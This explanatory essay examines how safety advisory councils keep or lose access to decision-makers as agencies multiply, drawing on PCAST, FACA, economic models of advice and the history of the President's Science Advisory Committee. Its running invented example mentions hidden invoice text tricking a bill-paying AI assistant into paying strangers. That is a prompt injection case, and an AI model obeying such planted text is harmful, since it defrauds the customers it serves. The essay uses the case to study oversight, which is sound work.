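# Internal safety advisory bodies and their access to decision-makers as agencies multiply

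## What is a safety advisory body, and what counts as access?

A safety advisory body is a standing group that advises a decision-maker on risk. The decision-maker is the person or board with the power to approve, change or stop the activity, and the advisory body can only warn them. Governments have set up such bodies for nuclear reactors, spaceflight and, more recently, artificial intelligence, and AI companies have set them up to review their own products. The members may be outside experts who meet a few times a year or employees who meet every week.

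Few safety advisory bodies are the decision-maker's only source of advice. A government with a council on some danger may later create an office to coordinate the departments involved, a task force for the urgent part of the problem, and advisers inside each department. Companies add review teams and committees in much the same way. Each addition can bring in knowledge that the council lacked, but it can also add a layer between the council and the decision-maker. How much the council loses depends on what its access consisted of.

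### Four kinds of body

It is safer to identify a safety advisory body by what it does with a judgement about risk than by its name. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), an overview for the US Congress, lists task forces, panels, commissions, working groups, boards, councils and conferences as names for what is in practice the same sort of committee.

An advisory body in the strict sense forms a view and gives it to decision-makers. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI, is one example. Another is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of roughly 30 scientists, engineers and executives whom the US president appoints. PCAST covers all of science policy, not just safety, but it is useful here because researchers have studied closely how it works.

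A coordinating body aligns several agencies or teams. The White House has one for science programmes, the National Science and Technology Council. Such a body need not have a view on risk, but it often assembles the papers that reach the decision-maker, which can make it a gatekeeper, meaning a person or office that controls which advice gets through.

An embedded adviser is an expert who works inside the department or team whose work she judges, so she sees trouble early. But her reporting line (the person or board she answers to and can take concerns to) may run through the head of that team, which makes it awkward to report that the head is wrong.

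A board committee with stop authority consists of a few members of a company's board of directors, or of an agency's governing board, who can delay or block an action. They don't have to persuade anyone, but they do have to know that there is something to stop. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them. Binding power is rare outside governing boards. Among the company ethics boards surveyed in the paper, only Meta's Oversight Board could overrule the company, and only on decisions about content on its platforms. Such power rests on a contract, so a company that defied a ruling would at worst face a claim for breach.

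### Five steps of access, in an invented case

In practice, a safety advisory body's access to decision-makers has five steps: obtaining information, setting the agenda, being heard before a decision, receiving a reply, and leaving a record. Advice can be lost at any of them.

Suppose that a company is about to launch a software assistant that pays bills from a customer's bank account. The company has a safety council of nine outside experts. The chief executive will decide on the launch, and a launch office collects the papers for her. (The company, the council and the product are all made up.)

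In testing, engineers found that text hidden in an invoice could trick the assistant into paying a stranger. It happened in 6 of 300 trials. The council receives this figure, accurately reported, on page 140 of a test report two days before it meets. Schuett and colleagues describe how a company can leave an ethics board uninformed by withholding or misrepresenting information, but also by sending it late or burying it in a long document. The company may do any of this unintentionally. They propose that the board gather some information itself, through document requests and a few trusted employees, and cross-check it, since a whistleblower's account may be as slanted as management's. If no member reads page 140, the four remaining steps will do nothing about this hazard.

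Suppose one member does reach it. The launch office wrote the agenda, which covers whether the warning screen is clear enough but not whether the assistant should make payments at all. A council that cannot add an item, or call a meeting without the company's consent, can answer only the questions the company thought to ask. PCAST works under a mild form of this limit. Its members may propose subjects for study, but the president's science adviser approves the final choice after consulting the president and senior White House staff, according to *Public advocates, private advisors* (Evans and Matthews, 2024).

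The council forces the subject on to the agenda anyway and advises a three-month delay, but the chief executive had promised the launch date to partner banks a fortnight earlier, so the council is heard too late. Something similar happened at Axon, a maker of police equipment. Its AI ethics board had run for three years when the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting it first. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The launch office might also distort the council's advice by summarising four pages of objections as "council broadly supportive, with comments", and the chief executive would believe that she had heard the council's view.

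The next step is a reply, but the council receives none, so it does not know whether the chief executive read the advice, rejected it, or thought the flaw was already fixed. Even if the answer were no, a sentence of reasons would let the council correct a factual mistake or take the matter to the directors. US law requires the White House science office to report each year on what it did in response to PCAST's recommendations. The report goes to the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal advisory committees. A yearly report helps anyone checking later, but it would do little for a council advising on a product that ships on Monday.

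Eight months later, thieves use the invoice trick and customers lose money. The minutes read only "launch discussed". Without a record of what the council advised, and when, neither the directors nor a regulator can tell whether the warning never reached the decision-makers or was overruled. Such a record can be kept private. The rules of Meta's Oversight Board require its minutes to reach members within a week, but the minutes are not published. PCAST's draft proposals and internal correspondence also stay unpublished, because people speak more freely when they do not expect their words to be made public.

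### Access, influence and borrowed authority

A council can pass through all five steps without changing any decision. Influence means a change in a decision that would not have happened without the advice, and that counterfactual is hard to establish. Evans and Matthews credit a 2015 PCAST report on hearing technology with leading the US drug regulator to allow over-the-counter hearing aids. This is about as clear an example as the field offers, but they do not test whether the regulator would have acted anyway, and they close by noting that research still needs a measure of expert influence. Advice can also have influence without formal access. In the invented company, an engineer with no formal standing might persuade the chief executive in a lift to have the payments feature switched off.

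Advice also has uses that have little to do with improving a decision. In *Negotiated expertise in policy-making*, Krick (2015) studied four committees that the German federal government had set up in social policy and in science and technology policy. She found that the government used them both instrumentally, to solve a problem, and symbolically, to substantiate a position by drawing on the members' standing. In Evans and Matthews's account, the symbolic role also includes backing a position that the government had already settled on and putting off a decision. Krick's committees mixed academics with officials and interest groups, so her findings apply to an in-house safety council only by analogy, though the analogy is close. For example, the company with the bill-paying assistant could truthfully say in a press release that "an independent safety council reviewed this product", and so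 use the council's standing to support a launch that the council had advised against.

One body often plays both roles. The same council might get the warning screen rewritten and also lend its reputation to the launch. Evans and Matthews look for signs of which role dominates. Independence, private deliberation, substantive proposals and little publicity point to an instrumental role; visible dependence on the host, controlled discussion and a flattering public image point to a symbolic one. They find signs of both roles in PCAST under every president since 1990. These signs concern a body's form, however, and Evans and Matthews count well-developed recommendations as strong evidence of an instrumental role even when nobody acts on them. A safety council could therefore score well without ever affecting a launch. For a body meant to warn, it may be more informative to compare when the council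 gave its advice with when the decision-maker became committed.

### Who controls the adviser

Whether a council can say something unwelcome depends partly on where it sits and who controls it. In 1995 the political scientist John Halligan classified governments' advisers by those two factors. His scheme, as reproduced in *Theorising policy advisory system management* (Marciano and Craft, 2023), is slightly shortened below.

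| Location | High government control | Low government control |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Senior departmental advisers; central strategy units | Holders of statutory appointments |
| Elsewhere inside government | Political advisers; temporary policy units; parliaments such as the House of Commons | Permanent policy units; statutory authorities; legislatures such as the US Congress |
| Outside government | Firms and non-profits on contract; community bodies subject to government | Trade unions, interest groups and community groups |

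The scheme separates whether advisers are independent from whether they are outsiders, two questions that people tend to confuse. An outsider on contract can be more compliant than an insider with statutory job protection. In the middle row, much of the difference depends on whether a unit is temporary or permanent. Companies face the same trade-off. Schuett and colleagues expect internal ethics boards to get information more easily, but senior management can disband one at will, and its members have less protection if they argue for something unpopular.

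Halligan's critics think the grid leaves out too much. Craft and Howlett (2012), in *Policy formulation, governance shifts and policy influence*, argue that sources of advice have multiplied and the line between inside and outside has blurred, so influence now depends more on the content of advice than on the adviser's location. They present this as a revised approach, with hypotheses for others to test. It fits the engineer in the lift better than it fits page 140, where the content was excellent but the chief executive never saw it. Marciano and Craft object to the grid's stress on control. A government may have full power over its advisers and leave them alone, or it may want to rearrange them and lack the means. It can also favour some advisers and sideline others without abolishing any. Their cases are well-known ones from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, so by their own account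 the argument does not generalise safely. Sidelining still matters here, because a decision-maker can start consulting someone else even while a council keeps its charter, members and budget.

Evans and Matthews analyse control through three kinds of autonomy. Legal autonomy concerns the rules that limit a committee's operations. PCAST exists by executive order, which the president renews every two years, and its members serve at his pleasure. Organisational autonomy concerns the members and staff and, in PCAST's case, who leads them. The president's science adviser chairs or co-chairs the council, which is unusual for a US advisory committee. Economic autonomy concerns who pays and who has a say in planning the work.

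A committee funded entirely by its host looks dependent, but Evans and Matthews cite the view of Bressers and colleagues that public funding protects a committee from having to raise money from people with a stake in its advice. PCAST was so short of money under President Clinton that one member, David Shaw, paid for a report on education technology that he was chairing. Meta's arrangement for its Oversight Board is a sort of compromise. The company pays several years' money in advance into a trust, which funds the board, and this makes it harder for Meta to use the next year's budget to pressure the board.

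A host wants advice that fits its needs, so advisers have to work closely with it, but the public wants them to look independent, which requires some distance. Bressers and colleagues call this tension "contested autonomy". PCAST, for example, can try out its recommendations on officials before issuing them, which may improve the odds that someone acts on them but also gives the officials a chance to soften them.

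### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The United States has a general law on advisory committees, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which Congress passed in 1972 because they had multiplied. By 1970 a House committee was worried about their number and about how inconsistently they ran. In the 2023 fiscal year the Act covered 1,021 committees. Stuessy and Marchsteiner set out its main requirements. A committee must have a charter and a membership "fairly balanced" in its points of view, meet in public, and open its records to inspection. It may only advise, and federal officials make the final decision. Agencies must announce meetings at least 15 calendar days in advance, according to Evans and Matthews (2024). Officials can close a meeting on grounds such as national security or privacy, and practice has varied widely. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology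 (PCAST) held 11 closed plenary meetings in three years under the first President Bush and one in the following 16 years, but all 46 of its meetings under President Obama had a closed portion. Evans and Matthews read this privacy as a source of autonomy from government control. It certainly helps candour, but the official who can close a meeting also chairs it, so the government keeps some control.

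Much of the work falls outside these rules. GSA reasoned in *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001) that there was no legal basis for applying the Act to a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee, because such a subcommittee is not an "advisory committee" under the Act. The current regulation, *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (eCFR, 2025), keeps the exemption for a subcommittee that reports only to its parent, not directly to an official or agency. PCAST's working groups, typically of about ten people, do much of the drafting and arguing under this exemption, and the public does not see their meeting papers.

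The same regulation excludes groups whose attendees give individual advice, bodies that mainly carry out decisions, and committees made up wholly of federal employees. A coordinating body of officials from several departments therefore falls outside the Act, even when it decides which outside advice reaches the president. The eCFR text lists "access to key decisionmakers" among the things agencies are to provide for, in the same sentence as meeting space and equipment, and gives committees no right they could enforce in court.

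## Why would more advisers mean less influence for each?

A council with no enforceable right to a hearing depends on the decision-maker's willingness to listen, which it must share with every new adviser. As advisers multiply, the decision-maker can run short of time, and a coordinating office may start choosing what she sees. She may rely more on whichever adviser thinks most as she does, and departments with their own experts may stop telling the council what they know. All of this can happen without anyone wanting the council to fail. There is also a strong case that more advisers make decisions safer, and a council can lose most of its influence while decisions improve.

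### A fixed amount of attention

In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. He illustrated this with his neighbours' breeding pair of rabbits, observing that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce. Most of the cost of information falls on the reader rather than the writer. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Simon describes urging his friends to include their reading time when working out what their newspaper cost them.

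The chief executive of the invented company with the bill-paying assistant might have two hours a week for launch risks. While the safety council is her only adviser, it gets both hours. If the company adds a privacy team, a security team, a legal committee and an outside auditor, and she divides her time evenly, the council gets 24 minutes, even though nobody has demoted it. The five advisers also have little reason to write less, since reading their reports takes up her time rather than theirs.

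Simon also argued that a new unit reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces. A privacy team passes this test if it reads 300 pages of test results and sends the chief executive one page. It fails if it reads the same pages and adds a 20-page report to what she was already getting. More advisers therefore need not mean more reading, but a unit that passes the test has judged most of what it read unimportant, and it may have left out the council's objections.

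### Who writes the summary

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the right to decide, which they call formal authority, from effective control over the decision, which they call real authority. Their model has a boss and a subordinate who looks for projects on her behalf. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever he proposed. If she fails and he succeeds, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice might be much worse. Her expected benefit is

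*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*,

less the cost of her own effort. *B* is the value to her of her favourite project, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that value she can expect from his favourite.

The chance that the subordinate effectively decides is (1 − *E*) × *e*. As an invented example, suppose he is informed 90% of the time. If she can master 60% of the questions that reach her, he effectively decides 36% of them. If more questions reach her and she can master only 20%, he decides 72%, although her formal powers have not changed.

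Overload therefore moves control towards whoever writes the proposal. If several advisers send their views through one coordinating office, that office is likely to gain control, rather than the council. Urgency also weakens oversight. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. They also find that a subordinate gains control when he has several superiors who must all agree before they can intervene. Under such a rule, four offices might each have doubts about a launch at different times, and the product team could still go ahead.

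Overload has a benefit in the model, though, because a subordinate who expects the boss to leave his proposals alone works harder at finding good ones. Aghion and Tirole show that, in a sense, the best organisations are always overloaded. A busy chief executive may get more initiative from her launch office than an idle one would. Whether she also gets more safety depends on *α*, the degree to which the office shares her goals.

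A gatekeeper can also keep a question from coming up at all. In a note to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George repeats an example from his colleague I. M. Destler. Within the US government, only the Army really wanted biological weapons, and within the Army, mainly the branch that specialised in them. Yet the question never reached the President, because neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State would accept the political damage of recommending a change. Destler gave much of the credit for President Nixon's later renunciation of the weapons to a system of studies run through the National Security Council, a coordinating body. So a central staff can bring a decision-maker questions that the departments have held back, though whether it does may depend on what she asks for.

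### Which adviser to believe

A decision-maker who cannot hear everyone has to choose whom to hear, and economists have studied what she should do if her advisers have aims of their own. They model "cheap talk", which is advice that is free to give and binds nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) starts with a single expert. In the simplest version, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the expert sees it. The decision-maker wants her level of caution to match the danger, but the expert wants her to be a little more cautious than that.

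If the decision-maker took the expert's figures at face value, he would inflate them. She knows this and would discount them, so he can credibly report only a rough band, not an exact figure. When the expert wants 0.025 more caution than she does, the most informative arrangement has four bands: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.6, and 0.6 to 1. She sets caution at the midpoint of the band he reports. An expert who sees a danger of exactly 0.6, on the border between the top two bands, would like caution of 0.625. This is halfway between the 0.45 and the 0.8 that his two possible reports would produce, so he gains nothing by misreporting.

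The bands get wider in the direction the expert leans. A cautious adviser can say quite precisely that something is safe, but his "dangerous" covers everything from 0.6 up. If he wants at least 0.25 more caution than the decision-maker does, nothing he says is credible. This bias need not involve dishonesty. A company sets up a safety council to care more about safety than the launch office does, and that greater concern makes the council's alarms less informative to a chief executive who cares less.

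In *A Model of Expertise* (1999), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan added a second expert. Both experts know the true danger and speak in turn, in public. If both lean the same way, the decision-maker does best to consult only the one whose aims are closer to her own. Even the other expert would agree to this before learning the facts. Consulting both can also lead to worse decisions. In one example, the experts want 1/40 and 1/9 more caution than she does, and the breaks between the bands fall at about 0.006, 0.12 and 0.34, so everything above 0.34 gets the same response. Her average squared error is then three times what it could have been with the first expert alone. She could avoid this by ignoring the second expert.

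Suppose a company puts a safety adviser inside the product team who is slightly more cautious than the chief executive, while its safety council is much more cautious than she is. In the model, she should listen to the adviser and drop the council, even if she is open-minded and has no wish to hear good news. But the experts in the model know exactly the same things. A real council adds information if one of its members has read page 140 of the test report and the embedded adviser has not. Krishna and Morgan also note that the decision-maker would surely benefit from two experts if neither knew that she was consulting the other.

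Decision-makers also have a political reason to prefer the insider. *Comment* (Destler, 1972), a reply to George, quotes Theodore Sorensen, a former aide to President Kennedy. Sorensen thought that a president who chooses between conflicting advice also chooses between advisers, and will listen more to the one who must carry out the decision than to a "kibitzer". A safety council does not carry out decisions, so by this reasoning its members would have less influence than the officials who do.

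When experts lean in opposite directions, however, Krishna and Morgan show that consulting both helps unless both are extremists or an extremist speaks last. Even two experts who would have revealed nothing alone can together reveal the exact truth over part of the range. In the published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), they add that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal may bring out the whole truth. A cautious council is therefore more useful alongside a launch office that is eager to ship, as long as the chief executive hears them argue. She loses that benefit if the launch office summarises the council's case for her, because both arguments then reach her from the same side.

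These models treat the danger as a single number. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that when the question has several parts, a decision-maker with more than one expert can generally learn everything, however far the experts' aims are from hers. She does this by asking each expert about the part where his interests match hers. The launch office may argue over the length of a delay but have no stake in which of two safeguards the engineers install, so she can trust it on the safeguards and ask someone else about the delay.

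Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested the idea in a laboratory with two advisers and a two-part problem, where each part had two possible answers. The decision-maker learned more from two advisers than from one, though how much depended on whether interests matched on each part and on how many different messages the advisers could send. The setting was very simple, but the result suggests that a new adviser adds most on subjects where he has nothing to gain by slanting his report.

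### When departments have their own experts

A council rarely collects its own data. It depends on departments or product teams, which send raw results partly because they need help understanding them. Once a team has its own expert, it may send the expert's conclusion instead. The 6 failures in 300 trials on page 140 might become "payment fraud: low risk, fix in progress". The council would lose both the figure and the chance to compare results across teams. If three product teams each saw a couple of failures in a hundred trials, each team's expert might reasonably blame a local fault, while a council with all three sets of results could notice the same invoice trick in each.

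No model described here covers this situation exactly, but two are relevant. Aghion and Tirole find that when a subordinate's aims differ enough from those of a boss with formal authority, he may tell her less than he would if the decision were his own, because he fears that she will use the information to overrule him. When their aims are close, her authority can make him tell her more. A product team that expects the council to recommend a delay has a similar reason to withhold information, and it loses its main reason to share it once it can interpret its own tests.

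The other model concerns what experts choose to find out. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), an expert who can decide alone learns only which action suits him. If he must persuade a decision-maker instead, she discounts advice based only on that knowledge. In some problems this pushes him to gather information that is equally useful to both of them, and the decision-maker then does better by taking his advice than by letting him decide. By analogy, an embedded expert who makes the decisions in his department has little reason to study what the centre needs to know, but he has more reason if he must convince a council.

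The embedded expert still sees things that no council would. He might have caught the invoice trick in the second week of testing and had it fixed before anyone wrote page 140. Customers would have been safer, though the council would have had less information.

### The case for many advisers

George (1972) made the best-known argument for competing advisers. His system, which he called multiple advocacy, turns disagreements inside an organisation into a balanced debate before the executive. She must make sure that somebody speaks for each serious option, make up for differences in the resources that advocates need, and spot breakdowns in the process before they affect her choice. Advocates' resources include access to the president and the president's trust, responsibility for carrying out a policy, and allies in Congress or the press. When he discussed task forces, George added that giving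 every agency a seat is not enough, because the people in the seats need weight, competence and bargaining skill.

On this view, the harm comes from inequality among advisers, as when a part-time council with no staff faces a launch office that sees the chief executive every morning. The number of advisers does little harm in itself. Adding a token sceptic would not fix the inequality. George cites James Thomson's account of how devil's advocates on Vietnam policy became domesticated, so that their dissent no longer troubled anyone.

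Someone has to run the debate among advisers. *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens's study of the Carter years, describes this "custodian" as the president's National Security Advisor, who manages the process while advisers argue in front of the president. Destler thought this role was the weak point. He wrote that George had defined it carefully but had said very little about where the custodian would get the leverage to perform it. George conceded that fast-moving crises also strain the system just when a many-sided debate matters most.

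The evidence is favourable but thin. A review thirty years later, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), found that practices of this kind had helped uncover avoidable errors, but were hard to evaluate because governments had applied them unevenly. George could draw on some laboratory work, such as Joseph Bower's 1965 study of 58 simulated budget committees, each made up of three business students. But Bower's groups decided by majority or unanimity, and he did not test the rule that matters most here, in which a leader listens to the argument and then decides alone.

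Martin Landau (1969), in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, defended overlap on different grounds. He had been on an airliner with a faulty rudder, which the pilot landed safely using other features of the aircraft. Landau thought that reformers who strip out every duplicate office were removing the same kind of protection from government. He relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's result that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. Landau wrote that arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable*, 2022). If two independent parts each fail once in 10,000 uses, both fail together once in 100 million.

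The value of a second safety council depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines in 1982 when it flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean. The industry had considered this kind of failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat the signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down after receiving a number too large for it to handle. Its identical backup did the same, and the rocket broke up. A second council with the same training, test report and blind spots as the first would be a backup of this kind.

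Downer also points out that redundant parts need a mechanism to manage them, and that duplicating that mechanism requires another one above it. Some of these mechanisms are single points of failure. In an organisation with several councils, the coordinating office is a single point of failure in the same way.

Unlike engines, people also react to having a backup. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who chooses how many agencies to give a task. Extra agencies can help if their aims differ from hers, but they help less if even one of them has roughly the same aims as she does. Several agencies can also do worse than one, because each may leave the work to the others. If three councils all received page 140, each could assume that another had read it.

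### One council or three

In an example with made-up numbers, one council detects a given hazard with probability 0.6 and the decision-maker always hears it, so a warning gets through with probability 0.6. If three councils that judge independently replace it, each detects the hazard with probability 0.6, but the decision-maker, with no more time than before, hears each only one time in three. Each council then gets a warning through with probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. The probability that at least one warning arrives is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, which is lower than with the single council. With ten councils, each heard one time in ten, it falls to 0.461.

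If the decision-maker hears each of the three more than about 44% of the time, a warning is more likely to get through than with the single council. If she always hears all three, a warning gets through with probability 0.936, which is the full benefit of redundancy that Landau described.

Shared judgements reduce the gain. Suppose that half the time the three councils rely on the same evidence, so they all detect the hazard or all miss it. If each council is heard one time in three, the chance of a warning falls to 0.455, and the hearing rate they need rises to about 51%. A shared channel is worse still. If a single office passes on either everything or nothing, independent judgement doesn't help much.

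| Three councils, each detecting with probability 0.6 | Chance a warning arrives, at one hearing in three | Hearing rate needed to match one council that is always heard |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgements, separate hearings | 0.488 | 44% |
| Same judgement half the time, separate hearings | 0.455 | 51% |
| Same judgement every time, separate hearings | 0.422 | 100% |
| Independent judgements, one shared hearing | 0.312 | 64% |

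Advisers can reach similar judgements even when their evidence differs. Krishna and Morgan mention work by Ottaviani and Sørensen on experts who care about their reputation for being right. When such experts speak in turn, they may set aside their own information and follow those who spoke earlier.

The arithmetic leaves out false alarms. If three independent councils each wrongly object to one safe product in ten, about 27 safe products in a hundred will draw at least one objection. A chief executive who has heard that many mistaken objections may well listen less, which would lower the hearing rate on which the rest of the arithmetic depends.

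It also shows why a council's influence is a poor measure of safety. Assume that any warning that arrives changes the decision. A council then has influence only when its own warning arrives and no other does, because influence depends on what would have happened otherwise. A single council has influence with probability 0.6. With three councils and one hearing in three, each has influence with probability 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. If the decision-maker always hears all three, that probability falls to 0.096, but she misses only about one hazard in sixteen. New councils may therefore be worth having even if they reduce the influence of existing ones.

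### Crowded out, or unwelcome?

A council may have lost influence simply because the decision-maker disliked its advice, rather than because the number of advisers grew. Either explanation could apply to the US President's science committee, for example. The two explanations would lead an observer to expect different evidence, and they call for different remedies. A rule that guarantees a council ten minutes with the chief executive would do little if she has already made up her mind about the council.

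| What to look at | If other advisers crowded the council out | If the decision-maker disliked the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Which advice fails | All kinds, including advice she would welcome | Mainly advice against her plans |
| Where it stops | Before it reaches her, or it arrives late or shortened | After she has read it |
| The same advice from someone else | She acts on it | She rejects it again |
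| When the decline begins | When a new office opens or her workload jumps | After a particular quarrel |
| A new decision-maker, with the same offices | The decline continues | Access recovers |

The response to harmless advice is probably the most telling of these signs. In the invented company, the chief executive has no reason to resist clearer wording on the warning screen. If the council's suggestions on that subject also go unanswered, dislike is a poor explanation. Crowding-out is a poor explanation if she adopts those suggestions within a week and ignores the council only on delays.

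Timing is easier to observe but harder to interpret, because a decision-maker who is tired of a council may create a new office to have someone else to consult. The office would then look like the cause of the council's decline when it was a result of the quarrel. The test is cleaner when a legislature or court imposed the new body for reasons unrelated to the council. The effects of a new adviser and a quarrel are even harder to separate when a decision-maker chooses the most congenial adviser, since she needs both a rival to turn to and a preference for what the rival says. It helps to know whether she ever overruled the council before she had an alternative, and whether she still consults it when the new adviser is away.

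## Why did the US President's science committee lose its place?

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a group of outside scientists, advised the White House from 1957 until President Nixon abolished it in 1973. In its first three years it helped President Eisenhower decide on nuclear testing, missiles and spy satellites. Later, new offices took over much of its work, two presidents stopped listening to its chairmen, and some of its current and former members publicly opposed government plans. Any of these could explain why it was abolished, but they happened at different times, which helps to distinguish their effects.

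### The committee's best years

PSAC's obscure predecessor was a science committee that President Truman set up in 1951 inside the Office of Defense Mobilization, which handled production for the Korean War. *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President* (Pielke and Klein, 2009) reports that some members thought it a "good-for-nothing committee" because the president neglected it.

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. President Eisenhower saw more scientists in the next two weeks than he had in the previous year. The physicist Isidor Rabi's committee recommended that he appoint a science adviser in the White House. Scientists had wanted such a post for years, and it gave Eisenhower something to show a worried public.

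Within about a month Eisenhower had moved the committee into the White House and given two jobs to James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). As special assistant for science and technology, Killian was a full-time presidential aide. As chairman of PSAC, he could call on its members and on panels of outside specialists. Eisenhower promised him information from every part of the government. PSAC therefore depended largely on Killian for both information and access to the president, and it stood to lose both if the president stopped listening to him.

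Killian and his successor, the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky, had easy access to Eisenhower and routinely attended the National Security Council (NSC), where the president discusses defence and foreign policy. *Presidential Science Advice* (Simmons, 1975), a memo for President Ford's staff, attributes the committee's early success partly to its members' shared past. They had worked together during the war, on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos or on radar at MIT, and knew each other's weak points.

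*Presidential Science Advising* (Kistiakowsky, 1974) describes several decisions that the committee changed. In 1959 the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission were pressing for new nuclear tests, which would have ended talks with the Soviet Union on a test ban. A study for the president persuaded him that the case was weak, and the talks went on. Another panel found fault with the Army's plan to test its anti-missile system against its own short-range rockets. The Pentagon switched to Air Force missiles, over the intense objections of the Secretary of the Army, whose home state built the rockets. Kistiakowsky is judging his own work, but a decision against a determined service secretary is fairly good evidence of the committee's influence.

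Much of PSAC's advice concerned what not to build, an attitude the historian Zuoyue Wang calls "technological skepticism". *Living in the shadow of Sputnik* (Wang, 2007) describes Eisenhower choosing between two camps of scientists. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, wanted a massive build-up of nuclear weapons, while Rabi recommended more money for basic research and education. Eisenhower distrusted the enthusiasm for new weapons and sided with Rabi's camp. PSAC thus owed its early access partly to its agreement with Eisenhower, since it was telling a sceptical president that many expensive projects were unsound.

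Pielke and Klein, who interviewed seven science advisers, think scientists later turned these few years into a myth. Even Eisenhower warned, as he left office, that public policy could become captive to a "scientific-technological elite".

### Rivals that PSAC helped to create

PSAC found few scientists in senior government posts and worked hard to get more appointed. Kistiakowsky credits the committee and the special assistant with helping to create a research director at the Pentagon, reviving the post of science adviser at the State Department, and urging departments without a research chief to appoint one. By 1974 he thought the government had, if anything, too many such officials.

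| Date | New body or staff | Overlap with PSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower years | Director of Defense Research and Engineering | Gave the Secretary of Defense his own expert on weapons |
| 1958 | National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | Ran the civilian space programme |
| 1958 | National Aeronautics and Space Council | Advised on space policy; the same law created it and NASA |
| Eisenhower years | Federal Council for Science and Technology | Coordinated the agencies' science policies |
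| Recommended in the Eisenhower years | Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Worked on test bans and arms control |
| From 1961 | Larger NSC staff; Office of Systems Analysis at the Pentagon | Judged arms control proposals and weapons |
| Kennedy years | Office of Science and Technology (OST), with a basis in statute | Supplied staff to PSAC and the science adviser |
| By the early 1970s | Council on Environmental Quality; a national council on marine resources | Covered subjects on which PSAC had begun to report |

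The President's Science Advisory Committee lost much of its influence on national security under President Kennedy, although its role in civilian research grew. This happened even though Kennedy was close to his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner of MIT. Simmons thought no other adviser had such an informal relationship with a president. Kistiakowsky attributes the loss partly to two forceful newcomers, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and national security assistant McGeorge Bundy, who both built up their own staffs. Over several years the Pentagon managed to bypass most of the criticism from the Office of Science and Technology, and Bundy was less keen than his predecessors to have the science adviser at White House meetings on security.

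The decision to go to the Moon is harder to interpret. In 1960 a PSAC panel had put the cost at about $30 billion, and Eisenhower had rejected the project out of hand. According to Simmons, when Kennedy approved it in May 1961 he worked mainly through the Space Council, under Vice President Johnson, and PSAC had little part in the choice. The Space Council seems to have crowded PSAC out, but Kennedy might have overruled PSAC even if it had been his only source of advice. Kistiakowsky recalls that Kennedy, too, had been unenthusiastic about the project until the failed invasion of Cuba and the first Soviet manned flight left him wanting something spectacular.

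The committee still had successes. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* presents the committee's report on the long-term hazards of pesticides as an example of the system at its best. PSAC took up the subject in 1962 and 1963, after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. The new security staffs were already in place by then, but they had no reason to compete with PSAC over pesticides.

### Trouble inside the science office

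OST was meant to strengthen PSAC, but it also created problems. Simmons traces the office to an Eisenhower executive order and says Kennedy later gave it a statutory basis. *Tumult* (Stever 2002), a chapter from a later science adviser's memoirs, credits Wiesner with creating it because he needed more staff. Either way, Congress now paid for part of the White House science operation and could question it, while the adviser's private counsel to the president remained confidential.

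Eugene Skolnikoff, who had served on the adviser's staff, and Harvey Brooks, a PSAC member for ten years, thought OST had taken on too much. *Science Advice in the White House?* (Skolnikoff and Brooks, 1975) describes how OST came to promote particular programmes in oceanography, atmospheric science and water resources while also judging them for the president. Other agencies began to see it as a biased competitor, which damaged its credibility even on subjects where it had no programme to defend.

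PSAC's membership also changed. From 1959 it deliberately recruited younger people and members from medicine, the social sciences and industry. By 1971, according to membership records at the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the members included the sociologist James Coleman, the future senator Daniel Moynihan and the computer entrepreneur Kenneth Olsen. The committee needed people like these to advise on food, pollution or education. But Kistiakowsky complained that only a few members now knew enough about any given subject, and the rest were uninvolved. Members had come to act more as chairmen for the panels than as participants in a common discussion.

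PSAC and OST released some 60 public reports through 1972, but Kistiakowsky doubted that they had contributed much to policy in the last six or seven years. Skolnikoff and Brooks found that for almost every crisis of the 1970s, an earlier report had foreseen the problem and recommended research. They blamed both the readers and the way the reports were written. The energy report, for instance, did not say how a shortage might affect the economy or foreign policy, so a president had little reason to see it as his problem. PSAC had considered such questions the politicians' business.

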